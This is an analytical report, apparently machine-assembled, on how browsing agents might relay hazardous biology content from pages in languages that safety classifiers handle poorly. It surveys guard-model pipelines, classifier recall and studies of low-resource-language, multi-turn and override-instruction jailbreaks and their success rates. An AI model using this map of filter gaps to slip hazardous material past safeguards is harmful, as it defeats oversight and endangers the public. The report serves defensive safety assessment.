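# Hazardous Web Sources in Languages That Safety Classifiers Read Poorly: Judging the Risk for Browsing Agents

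## How a browsing agent reads a page, and where hazard filters sit

A browsing agent is a language model that issues search queries, opens web pages and writes an answer from what it reads. A well-known example is ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes it as a merger of an earlier research tool, which compiled long reports from many sources, with a model that operates a remote browser. Most of what such an agent opens is harmless, but a small part of the web could help someone do serious damage, for instance with a dangerous pathogen. Developers therefore run classifiers alongside their agents to try to catch this material.

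These classifiers work better in some languages than in others. The model that writes the answer may still process a page in Mongolian or Amharic well enough to report its contents in English. When both are true, a hazardous page can get past a classifier that would have stopped its English equivalent, and the user may receive the hazardous information in English. Judging how serious this is for a given agent starts with knowing which text each classifier receives, and in which language.

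### From the user's message to the answer

Suppose a user asks, in English, how herders in Mongolia brought a livestock disease under control in the 1980s. The agent's underlying model is the language model that reads the retrieved pages and writes the answer. Before it processes the question, the developer can run a guard model, a separate classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe and is usually a smaller language model. Running the guard model on the user's message is a request check. The check uses only the user's words, so it can't distinguish a scholar from a would-be poisoner if both word the question the same way.

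The underlying model then writes a search query, perhaps first in English and then in Mongolian when the English results are too few. A classifier could check the query too, although it contains little text. The query sometimes reveals more than the message did, because the model has broken the question into parts. The search engine returns addresses, titles and short extracts, and a developer can compare the addresses with a list of forbidden sites without reading the pages. Researchers measure this stage by evidence recall, the share of documents needed for an answer that appear in the agent's search results. Poor evidence recall in a language gives crude protection against hazardous pages in that language, because the agent can't repeat the contents of pages it doesn't find.

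Next the agent opens a page, such as a scanned veterinary bulletin in Mongolian. A retrieval filter is a guard model that examines the page before the underlying model reads it. It is the only check whose input is the source's own words, so it has to work in whatever language the source is written in. Some agents also view pages as images through a visual browser, and a text classifier can't examine those pages until other software has extracted the text.

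The underlying model's interpretation of the page depends on how well it understands the language. The usual measure is oracle accuracy, the share of questions an agent answers correctly when given all the needed documents. The model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests, also applies at this stage. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests to which a model gives a harmful answer, measures how often that training fails. Developers can add further classifiers here. A monitor can check the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and other classifiers examine its activations, the internal numerical states it produces while generating text.

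The answer check comes last and applies a guard model to the final answer before the user sees it. In the Mongolian example, the request and answer checks handle English, and only the retrieval filter, and possibly a check on the query, has to handle Mongolian.

### Recall, misses and false alarms

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 retrieved pages, 50 are harmful and 950 are harmless. A filter flags 40 of the harmful pages and 19 of the harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful texts it flags, is 40 out of 50, or 0.80. Its miss rate, the share of harmful texts it lets through, is one minus recall, or 0.20, so ten harmful pages reach the underlying model. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless texts it flags, is 19 out of 950, or 0.02. Its precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, is 40 out of 59, or about 0.68.

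If the same filter screens 1,000 pages in a language it handles badly, again with 50 harmful ones among them, it might flag only 20 of the harmful pages and, as before, 19 harmless ones. Recall has halved to 0.40, and 30 harmful pages get through instead of 10, but the false positive rate is still 0.02. An operator who hears about the filter mainly through complaints over blocked pages would not notice the drop in recall.

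Precision needs more care than the other figures because it depends on the proportion of harmful texts. If only 5 pages in 1,000 were harmful, the original filter would flag 4 of them along with about 20 harmless ones, and its precision would drop to roughly 0.17 with no change to the filter. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on this proportion, so they are more reliable for comparing settings, provided the texts are of a similar kind.

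Most guard models produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a text counts as unsafe. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. If the developer uses one threshold for all languages, and harmful texts in some language tend to score lower than their English counterparts, the filter will miss more of them. So a gap in recall can come from the threshold as well as from the model's failure to interpret the text.

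The languages most at risk are usually low-resource ones, meaning those with little text available for training. Researchers often draw the line at under 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Because this threshold measures web text rather than speakers, a language with tens of millions of speakers can fall well below it. A small classifier trained mostly on English may also be weak in languages that nobody would call low-resource. The assessor is therefore interested in any language where the guard model in question misses much more hazardous content than it does in English.

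### Why developers filter pages at all

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a thorough attempt to keep hazardous knowledge out of language models, an approach one might hope would make the retrieval filter unnecessary. They removed documents about biological threats from the training text, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest, and then tested the models' knowledge.

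Their filter had two stages. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 biology documents, and a simple text search looked for those terms in the training data. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the pretraining set, stayed in without further review. The rest could go to a fine-tuned classifier, which separated threat-related documents from ordinary biology. In the stricter variant, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the term search had flagged. The whole process used less than 1% as much computation as training.

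The method worked on the model's own memory. The filtered models scored at about the level of chance on questions where they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, from a separate collection of scientific papers.

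A different test is more relevant to browsing agents. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had another model write a multiple-choice question for each, which an expert could answer unaided but a layperson would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. They tested their models "closed-book", with the question alone, and "open-book", with a passage containing the answer. Given the passage, both the filtered models and the unfiltered baseline did well. The filtered models could use information they had not learned in training once it was in the prompt, which is where a search tool puts the pages it fetches.

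This is good evidence for a limited claim. The models were small, and each passage was a short abstract certain to contain the answer. The models did not have to find the source, choose it from among others or reconcile it with them. But larger models are better at using the text they are given, so the result probably understates how much a current agent can do with a page.

O'Brien and colleagues found a countermeasure inside the model called circuit breaking, which is additional training that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. Models trained this way resisted answering even when given the passage. None of the defences held when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the open-book test. That combination is less of a worry for a closed commercial agent, which users cannot freely retrain, than for a model whose weights anyone can download.

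O'Brien and colleagues note in a footnote that if a search tool can fetch the hazardous page, a person could use the tool directly, so the model adds little. This objection has some force for an English speaker and an English page, but less when the user cannot read the page's language. That user would not know which words to search for, might not recognise the right document, and could not judge which paragraph matters. Browser translation helps, but the user still has to find the page first.

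Evidence on how much ChatGPT agent helps with biology questions is mixed. OpenAI reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that depended mainly on searching the literature. The agent answered four, while the earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. SecureBio's virologists also found the agent better than its predecessors at citing and locating obscure publications. But OpenAI also had people with technical training outside biology take two quizzes on biological agents, one with search engines and other ordinary resources and the other with ChatGPT agent as well. On one topic, scores averaged 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it; on the other, they averaged 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. OpenAI concluded that the agent had no large effect. Participants used the product's own interface, so the quizzes tested the agent together with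 its safeguards and can't show how much it would have helped if a filter had failed.

A retrieval filter for hazardous content also differs from a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of the user. Both examine retrieved text, but developers publish far more about injection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, reports that the model Sol scores 0.910 for robustness to injected instructions in search and function-calling. A page of laboratory instructions with no hidden commands would pass every test of that kind.

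### What developers have built, and what they disclose

OpenAI set up two biological classifiers in series to run on all of ChatGPT agent's traffic. A fast topical classifier first checks whether content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning monitor, which is a language model, identifies where the content falls in a taxonomy of biological threats, and this determines whether the user may see it. OpenAI says the pair "scans user messages, external tool calls, and the final model output".

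Whether ChatGPT agent's filters scan the text of a foreign-language page depends on what OpenAI means by "external tool calls". The phrase could cover only what the model sends out, such as a query or an address, or the whole exchange, including the page that comes back. OpenAI does not say which. The card's description of the reasoning monitor refers to "a particular generated response", which suggests a classifier built around the model's output. In a post about preparing for future AI capabilities in biology, OpenAI likewise writes that its filters block the model's response when they find something unsafe. A system could still scan page text along the way and act only on the answer. An assessor should treat page scanning in ChatGPT agent as unconfirmed and ask OpenAI about it.

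The topical classifier has a published recall of 0.960 and precision of 0.737, and the reasoning monitor has a recall of 0.838 and precision of 0.647. OpenAI tested the topical classifier on machine-labelled texts that resembled ordinary traffic, and chose a threshold to give recall of at least 0.95. It tested the reasoning monitor on a deliberately hard set of jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version and borderline cases, all labelled by biology experts. Multiplying the two recalls gives 0.80, but the test sets differ too much for this to estimate what the pair catches in use.

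The order of the two classifiers matters more for language coverage than either figure does. Content that the topical classifier fails to recognise as biology never reaches the reasoning monitor, so the system's recall cannot exceed the topical classifier's. A monitor that works well in Mongolian makes no difference if the topical classifier does not. The same limit applies wherever one stage decides what the next one receives, including in the training-data filter in *Deep Ignorance*. That filter's first stage is cruder still. It uses a list of English terms, which will match little in a page written in Amharic apart from the occasional species name in Latin letters.

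OpenAI gives neither figure by language, and an overall recall of 0.960 is consistent with almost any recall in a rare language. As a hypothetical example, if 2% of the harmful test texts were in languages where recall was only 0.20, recall of about 0.976 on the rest would still bring the average to 0.960. For the card's multilingual evaluation, OpenAI translated a set of expert-level tasks into several languages and measured the agent's accuracy in each. It also tested in multiple languages whether the model produces disallowed content, but reported those results by type of harm. The published results by language therefore cover the agent's capabilities but not how much its biological classifiers catch.

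According to the card, OpenAI blocks the agent from certain websites associated with harmful or illicit activity. The block works in any language once a site is listed, but the people compiling the list must first find the site, which is harder in languages they do not read. The card also reports findings from FAR.AI, a research organisation that spent 40 hours attacking the system. FAR.AI warned that relying heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use could create a single point of failure, but judged such monitoring more robust than checking only the final output. Such monitoring may have a further advantage for a page in Mongolian if the agent reasons about it in English, because the monitor would process the content in a language it handles well before the agent produces an answer.

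OpenAI's more recent documents describe more layers. For the GPT-5.6 models of July 2026, OpenAI added activation classifiers in sensitive domains, which can step in while the model is still generating an answer, and it scans certain conversations to block unsafe output in real time. The security vendor NeuralTrust, in a commentary on the models' system card, says the activation classifiers pause the text while a separate check determines whether it can continue. OpenAI's account of preparing its Astra model for release lists a similar combination against cyber misuse: trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection. Activation classifiers take their input from the underlying model rather than the page. If the model represents a hazardous procedure in much the same way whatever language it read it in, these classifiers might lose less recall across languages than a small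 text classifier does. This is a conjecture that a developer could easily test.

The layers can also fail one at a time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several configurations of the same model, some with the biological classifiers switched off. On a benchmark of requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders, an early version without classifiers refused 2.1% of the time, while earlier OpenAI checkpoints, also without classifiers, had refused every request. Versions with production safeguards blocked every request throughout. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off. As long as the classifiers worked, the early and updated versions would have looked identical to users. An assessor who counts on the model's own refusals to back up a weak filter therefore needs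 a measurement with the filter disabled. The safeguards part of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, is the place to look for the developer's own account of this generation of models.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a different response to a detection. When a classifier detects a harmful output or a request that asks the model Fable 5 for a restricted biology task, the system sends the user's request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. At launch, the system rerouted almost all biology queries. In an August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch and retrained it on new data, which cut biology-related reroutings by about 85%. Anthropic states that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it publishes no recall figure or results by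 language and does not say whether the classifiers examine retrieved pages.

Rerouting to a weaker model helps less when the danger lies on a page than when it lies in the model's own expertise, since *Deep Ignorance* shows that even a model with no knowledge of a subject can pass on what a passage contains. If the weaker model can open the same page, its weakness is only a partial protection, and other safeguards are still needed. The August change also narrowed what Anthropic calls a safety margin, a band of almost certainly benign content that the old classifier blocked as a precaution. A wide margin can hide poor performance in some languages, because a classifier can flag nearly any mention of biology without understanding the text very well. The narrower margin requires finer distinctions, and it would be useful to know whether recall held up equally outside English.

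Of these systems, only DeepResearchGuard, built by a university team, clearly inspects sources. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which is designed for agents that write long reports. It places a guard at four stages: the user's input, the research plan, the retrieved references and the final report. At the input, plan and output stages, the guard assigns a severity from 1 to 3. The highest grade stops the process or, for a plan, may send it back for replanning. At lower grades, the guard rewrites the text and lets it continue. At the research stage, the guard checks the address, title and content of every reference for signs of harm and scores each reference from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, authority and timeliness.

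This research stage gives a harmful reference the lowest score and a warning tag but still passes it, along with all the others, to the model that writes the report, so it is weaker than a filter. Detection was also poor. Of the five models Huang and colleagues tested, the best, GPT-5, caught 35% of cases on the more favourable of their two detection measures, and o4-mini caught 12%. (Their text names GPT-4o as the best, at 29%, which does not match their table.) The main text does not break these figures down by language, and any loss from unfamiliar languages would reduce detection further.

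Huang and colleagues tested the contribution of each stage by switching on the guards one after another, with o4-mini as the underlying model and a benchmark of 828 queries. The share of cases the system defended successfully rose from 32.4% with no guards to 45.1% with the input guard, 48.4% with the plan guard added, 50.1% with the research guard and 53.7% with all four. The research guard thus added less than two percentage points. This test is a poor measure of how useful it is to check pages, because many of the queries are harmful on their face, and a request check will always account for most of the gain on such a test. Measuring the value of a retrieval filter would require a benchmark of innocent-looking questions that lead to hazardous pages.

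DeepResearchGuard also asks the user to confirm or change a verdict when a guard's confidence falls below a threshold, and the user's label then overrides the guard's. This makes sense for an honest user who wants protection from bad sources. It suits pages in languages that the guard handles poorly badly, because the user may not be able to read them either, and a user with bad intentions would mark them safe.

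### Which language each check has to handle

Four pieces of text pass through the agent, and each can be in a different language. The table lists the main combinations. "Weak" means any language in which the system's guard models have much lower recall than in English.

| Request | Query | Page | Answer | Checks that must work in the weak language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | English | English | None |
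| English | English | Weak | English | Retrieval filter |
| English | Weak | Weak | English | Retrieval filter, and any check on the query |
| English | English or weak | Weak | Weak | Retrieval filter and answer check, and any check on a weak-language query |
| Weak | English | English | Weak | Request check and answer check |
| Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | All of them |

This report is about the two rows with an English request, a weak-language page and an English answer. They differ only in how the agent found the page. A search engine may return a foreign page for an English query, or the agent may search in the other language. A developer who logs queries can find out which happens more often. In both rows the retrieval filter is the only check on the page itself, and it is weakest on pages in these languages. If the system has no retrieval filter, as may be the case for some of the products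 above, no guard model examines the page, whatever its language.

When a user writes and reads only in a language the classifiers handle poorly, every check is impaired. This is arguably more dangerous than the English-to-English case, but it is also easier to discover, because a tester can translate a set of harmful requests and count how many the system answers. The English-to-English case is easy to overlook because both ends appear to have full coverage. The request check works best in English, so it will stop most openly harmful requests. The risk lies in requests that look harmless or ambiguous, where the hazard comes from the retrieved page. The answer check runs after the retrieval filter and handles English, but how often it catches what the filter missed has to be measured separately.

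The low-resource jailbreak studies, most of which involved no browsing, cover the row with a weak-language request, no foreign page and an answer in the user's language. Researchers have studied this row far longer than the others.

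## Reading the studies of jailbreaks in low-resource languages

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Since 2023, researchers have tested jailbreaks that change only the language of the request. They translate a list of harmful English requests and send each translation by itself to a model. People or another language model then label every reply as harmful, safe or invalid (nonsensical or irrelevant). The share labelled harmful is the attack success rate.

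### Refusal and classification

These rates measure how models respond to harmful requests, not how well safety classifiers detect harmful text. A model that refuses a request in Zulu has interpreted the request and acted on its own safety training, whereas a guard model only labels the text. An assessor needs the guard model's recall. Developers usually train the two kinds of model on different data, so either can be weak in a language that the other handles well.

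It is slightly harder to tell whether a commercial model itself produced a safe reply, because the company may run its own filters on requests sent through its API. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that such filters blocked under 1% of requests to xAI's Grok models in each of the four languages they checked, so nearly all the safe replies came from the models themselves.

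Refusal still matters for a browsing agent as a backstop to the retrieval filter, though these studies tested it without any retrieved pages.

### The 2023 findings

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, took 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard English test set, and translated them into twelve languages with Google Translate. They sent the translations to GPT-4, translated the replies back into English and labelled them by hand. GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 0.96% of the English originals. The rates for the four low-resource languages were 53.1% for Zulu, 43.1% for Scots Gaelic, 28.9% for Hmong and 16.0% for Guarani.

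The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the combined success rate for an attacker who tries each instruction in all four low-resource languages and succeeds if at least one reply is harmful. Extra attempts can only raise such a figure. If successes in the four languages had been independent, the combined rate would have been one minus the product of the failure rates, 1 − (0.469 × 0.569 × 0.712 × 0.840), or about 84%. The real figure is slightly lower because the same instructions tended to succeed in several languages. The 79% is a fair estimate of a persistent attacker's success rate, but the English figure beside it comes from one attempt per instruction.

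Many replies were unclear, meaning they were neither harmful nor refusals. In Hmong, GPT-4 refused only 4.6% of the instructions and gave unclear replies to 66.5%, often because it named the language or translated the instruction instead of answering. Excluding unclear replies, Hmong has the highest attack success rate of the four languages at 86%, ahead of Zulu at 76%. The published ranking therefore partly reflects how well GPT-4 could handle each language.

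In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced MultiJail, a test set that several later studies reuse. It contains 315 harmful English requests, most of them from red-teaming dialogues that Anthropic had published. Native speakers translated the requests into nine languages, and a second group of speakers checked a sample. Deng and colleagues counted languages with a share of Common Crawl above 1% as high-resource, those below the usual threshold as low-resource, and those in between as medium-resource. The low-resource languages were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

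GPT-4 gave harmful replies 0.95% of the time in English, compared with averages of 3.6% in the high-resource languages, 4.1% in the medium-resource ones and 10.2% in the low-resource ones. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, did so 0.63% of the time in English and 14.9% on average in the low-resource languages. Within that group, ChatGPT's rate was 28.3% in Bengali and 7.9% in Swahili.

Both papers tested the same version of GPT-4, and much of the difference between their rates of 10% and 79% comes from the choice of languages and from pooling. In Bengali, which both teams tested, the rates were close, at 13.3% for Yong and colleagues and 12.7% for Deng and colleagues. In Thai they were further apart, at 10.4% and 5.1%. When Deng and colleagues pooled their three low-resource languages by the same any-language rule, GPT-4's rate rose from 10.2% to 22.9%.

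Deng and colleagues repeated the test with an added English instruction meant to override the model's safety training. ChatGPT's rate was then 72.1% in English and averaged 80.9% in the other languages. Language made much less difference than it had without the instruction.

The usual explanation for the gap in plain requests is that a model learns from text in many languages, but most of its safety training is in English. It can therefore answer harmful requests in languages where it has not learned to refuse them as reliably. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, cites earlier work in which safety training cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. A small experiment by Deng and colleagues fits this account. They fine-tuned ChatGPT on 500 examples across ten languages, 30% of them about unsafe requests, and its average rate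 of unsafe responses outside English fell from 10.2% to just under 4%. Accuracy on two general reasoning tests was 41.4%, compared with 46.7% after fine-tuning without safety examples. The drop in unsafe responses suggests that developers could narrow the gap in later models with only a few hundred examples.

### What changed with newer models

By May 2026, plain translation had become a weak attack on the commercial models tested in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026). Marx and Dunaiski sent MultiJail requests in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies to more than 10% of the requests in any language, with rates of 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. English still had the lowest rate of harmful replies for every model.

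Marx and Dunaiski used only 47 requests, because they kept a request only if its translation back into English closely matched the original on three measures. In a sample that small, 17.4% is about eight harmful replies, and a model that gave none could still have a true rate of around 6%. The models were also old when the paper appeared, since all date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

The paper also overstates the improvement. It compares its results with a rate of 83.49% in Swahili from Deng and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5, but that figure comes from the runs with the added override instruction. On plain translations, GPT-3.5's rate in Swahili was 7.9%, lower than DeepSeek-V3's. The Zulu results are better evidence of a decline, although the requests were different. GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 53% of instructions in Zulu in 2023, and none of the seven newer models exceeded 17.4%.

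A closer match is *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025), which reused the 520 AdvBench instructions. In Bengali, GPT-4o gave harmful replies to 0.8% of them, compared with 13.3% for GPT-4 in 2023. The study also used 200 requests from HarmBench, a broader set that includes 28 on chemical and biological harm. On these requests, GPT-4o's rate of harmful replies was between 3% and 8% in all ten languages tested, and the rate for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 was between 1.5% and 6%. Sonnet 4's rate was highest in English and Swahili, which tied, and lowest in Bengali, so switching to a low-resource language was no longer a reliable way to get past its refusals.

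When Marx and Dunaiski instead spread a harmful goal over several turns of conversation, the rates ranged from 52.7% to 83.6% in English, depending on the model, and from 41.8% to 70.9% in Swahili. Replacing machine translation with native speakers raised the average by 12 to 13 percentage points in Xhosa and Zulu, which Marx and Dunaiski attributed to better translation. But having people conduct the conversations in English, where no translation was involved, raised the rate by 15 points, so human improvisation probably accounts for much of the gain in Xhosa and Zulu.

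### Separating the model, the request and the language

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They sent MultiJail's 315 requests in ten languages to 61 model configurations, ten times each, and collected about 1.9 million replies. A configuration is a model with particular sampling settings, which control how random its output is. The 61 configurations come from only 16 base models in five commercial families, and most are the smaller, cheaper versions.

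An attack success rate can rise because the model is unsafe, because the language is hard for every model, or because one badly translated request behaves oddly. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues borrowed item response theory, which examiners use to distinguish a pupil's ability from a question's difficulty. In their version, the model is the pupil, the request is the question and a safe reply is a correct answer:

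P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Zero gives 0.5, large positive numbers give values near 1, and large negative numbers give values near 0. The first inner bracket is the model's strength in the language, and the second is the difficulty of responding safely.

| Term | Depends on | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Model | How safe the model is in general |
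| δ | Model and language | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language than in English |
| β | Request | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ | Language | Difficulty the language adds for all models and requests |
| τ | Request and language | Further difficulty of this one request in this one language |
| α | Request | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

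In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. For a hypothetical model with θ = 1 and a request with β = −0.2 and α = 2, the probability of a safe reply in English is σ(2 × 1.2) = σ(2.4), or 0.92. If δ is −0.3 and γ is 0.2 in Swahili, the probability becomes σ(2 × 0.7) = σ(1.4), or 0.80. If the request also has a τ of 0.8 in Swahili, the probability drops to σ(2 × (0.7 − 0.8)) = σ(−0.2), or 0.45. A plain success rate would show the fall from 0.92 to 0.45, but not that most of it comes from τ, which is specific to this request.

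The replies alone do not determine the value of every term. If all requests are harder in Swahili, for example, a large γ would explain the data, but so would a large τ for each request. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero to anchor the scale. They also used a statistical assumption that keeps other values of τ small unless the data strongly support larger ones. They tested the selection on simulated data in which half the requests behaved differently across languages. In a simulation modelled on their own results, 27% of the chosen requests were unsuitable, so individual values of τ deserve some caution.

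The raw rates, which do not depend on those values, also show the most surprising result, that English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five Claude ones. Across the Grok models, 22.0% of replies in English were harmful, compared with 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models more often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as one would expect from the 2023 studies.

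Most of the configurations that were least safe in English came from one company, so this doesn't show that a third of all models are least safe in English. The group also changes with the requests. On a second test set, XSafety, English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones. One test set is therefore not enough for an assessor to label a model as safer or less safe in English.

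Averages also hide requests that go badly in a particular language. Of the requests outside the fixed 40, 44% were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, even after allowing for the general effect of the language. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The largest effects mostly involved concrete harms such as theft and weapons, although one request about stealing a car accounts for seven of the top fifteen. Repeating the same request also produced a mix of safe and harmful replies more often in low-resource languages, so someone who keeps asking has a better chance of getting a harmful reply than the average rate suggests.

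### Where the gap persists

Open models that anyone can download look much worse. In the HarmBench test by Atil and colleagues, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave harmful replies to 6% of requests in English, 45% in Swahili, 50% in Telugu and 54% in Bengali. The 70-billion-parameter version did so for 13.5% of requests in English and between 33% and 49.5% in the other three languages. These models date from 2024, but developers still build products on small open models, and some of those products browse the web.

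Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found an even wider gap in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. These figures count any reply that the judge did not class as a refusal, including confused ones. The stricter attack success rate was about 16% in Belarusian. The requests were machine-translated, and Ivanova checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which are related to the test languages or have lent them words.

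Other researchers have looked for the cause in models' activations. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal in English. They found it by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili push a model in the same direction. They computed the same difference in each language and measured how far it extends along the English one, as a percentage. A score of 100% means that harmful requests in that language move the model towards refusal as far as English ones do.

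Oppong and colleagues tabulated twelve combinations of language and model, covering Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The figure was about 27% for Swahili in Llama and below 10% for the other eleven. Six of those eleven were negative, meaning that a harmful request moved the model slightly away from refusal. The signal was about as weak when native speakers rewrote each request in more natural local terms.

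Oppong and colleagues interpret this as the models recognising a request's meaning without that meaning triggering the safety mechanism. They give an example of Mistral writing a fluent, harmful answer in Swahili. Yet their native-speaking reviewers rated Mistral's understanding as weak in all four languages, and a model that can't follow a request would also show little refusal signal. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the measurements are correlations. The paper gives no attack success rates because the researchers did not trust automatic judges in these languages. It is good evidence that small open models lack a refusal mechanism that works in every language, but it doesn't show how often they would give a usable harmful answer.

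Ivanova also changed the model's activations. Adding the English refusal direction while Qwen2.5-14B processed harmful requests cut compliance in Tajik from 92% to 43%, in Bashkir from 88% to 41% and in Belarusian from about 24% to 1%. The refusal mechanism therefore works at least partly in these languages, but harmful requests in Tajik and Bashkir rarely trigger it. It is unclear why, since pushing a model towards refusal does not show whether it had recognised the harm.

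### Why the results differ

The table lists the rates for translated requests without added jailbreak instructions. The last column gives the range across each study's low-resource languages. Ivanova's figures are compliance rates, while the others are rates of harmful replies.

| Study | Model | Judge of the replies | English | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 1.0% | 16.0–53.1% |
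| Deng and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 1.0% | 6.4–12.7% |
| Atil and colleagues, HarmBench | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 4.0% | 4.0–8.0% |
| Atil and colleagues, HarmBench | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | 6.0% | 45.0–54.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Grok models | GPT-5.2 | 22.0% | 12.3–15.4% |
| Ivanova | Qwen2.5-14B | WildGuard | 4.9% | 24.7–92.0% |

The choice of model probably affects the results most. Atil and colleagues used the same requests and the same judge for GPT-4o and Llama, and got very different results for the two models in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. The studies that report small gaps tested commercial models with extensive safety training, while those that report large gaps tested GPT-4 in 2023 or open models of modest size. None of the studies covers the models leading companies released in the second half of 2026.

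Results for the same developer's models can conflict. On MultiJail, Marx and Dunaiski found that DeepSeek-V3 was the least safe of the seven models they tested, and that it was safer in English than in Swahili. Zhang and colleagues used the same test set and found DeepSeek's chat model among the safest they tested, with about 3% harmful replies overall, and least safe in English. Zhang and colleagues probably tested a newer version. They also used human translations of all 315 requests, while Marx and Dunaiski used machine translations of 47.

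Translation quality has only a small effect on average results. Deng and colleagues found that 11.2% of replies were harmful with machine translation, compared with 10.2% with human translation. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to rate 945 of MultiJail's Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. About 11% had noticeable faults, but translation quality explained only around 1% of the variation in τ. Poor translations did produce some outliers. For example, the Bengali version of a request about stealing a car asks about warming one up, yet the judge marked 57% of the models' replies as unsafe. The models may have guessed the original meaning, or the judge may have marked harmless advice as unsafe.

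Those reassuring figures come from languages that translation software handles fairly well. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested models by having them translate texts through a series of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of them, produced good results for 97% of texts with well-resourced languages and 59% with low-resource African or South American ones. The next-best model reached 32% on the low-resource series. In a language like Guarani or Bashkir, a low attack success rate may just mean that the translation garbled the request.

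Incomprehension can make a model look safe even when the translation is good. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, reports that a model with no safety tuning scored well on refusal because it could not produce fluent Hausa. *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers ten African languages, similarly warns that poor writing can pass for a refusal. Zhang and colleagues checked whether this explained Grok's better results outside English and found signs of incomprehension in about 4% of its Javanese replies and under 2% of its Swahili ones. Removing those replies raised the Javanese figure from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the English one. Incomprehension doesn't explain Grok's results, but it could explain much of the apparent safety of a weaker model or of a model tested in a rarer language.

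The studies also score garbled replies differently. Yong and colleagues count them as failed attacks, which lowers the attack success rate. Zhang and colleagues treat them as missing data. Ivanova counts them as compliance, which raises the rate. A model that produced only gibberish in some language would score 0% by Yong's method and could score close to 100% by Ivanova's. A fair comparison of two languages therefore requires the shares of harmful, refused and invalid replies in each.

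The choice of judge can shift rates as much as the choice of language does. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as judge, the measured rate for GPT-4o mini rose from 6.6% to 9.7% on identical replies. If a judge is stricter in some languages than in others, a shift of that size can hide or create a gap for a model whose rates differ by only a few points between languages. Agreement between GPT-5.2 and human reviewers was nearly perfect in English and lower in Bengali, Javanese and Chinese, but the comparison used just 30 replies per language. MultiJail also adds some noise, since GPT-5.2 rated 45 of its 315 supposedly harmful requests as benign or mostly harmless. Ivanova's paper uses a guard model, WildGuard, as the judge and doesn't report its accuracy on refusals in Tajik or Bashkir.

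Classifiers can perform better in languages where models refuse less often. Atil and colleagues trained small classifiers on replies from one Qwen model and tested them on replies from other models. On replies to one type of jailbreak prompt, the classifiers did better in Telugu, Bengali and Swahili than in the other languages, although those were generally the languages in which the open models had most often answered plain harmful requests.

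## Reading guard-model evaluations language by language

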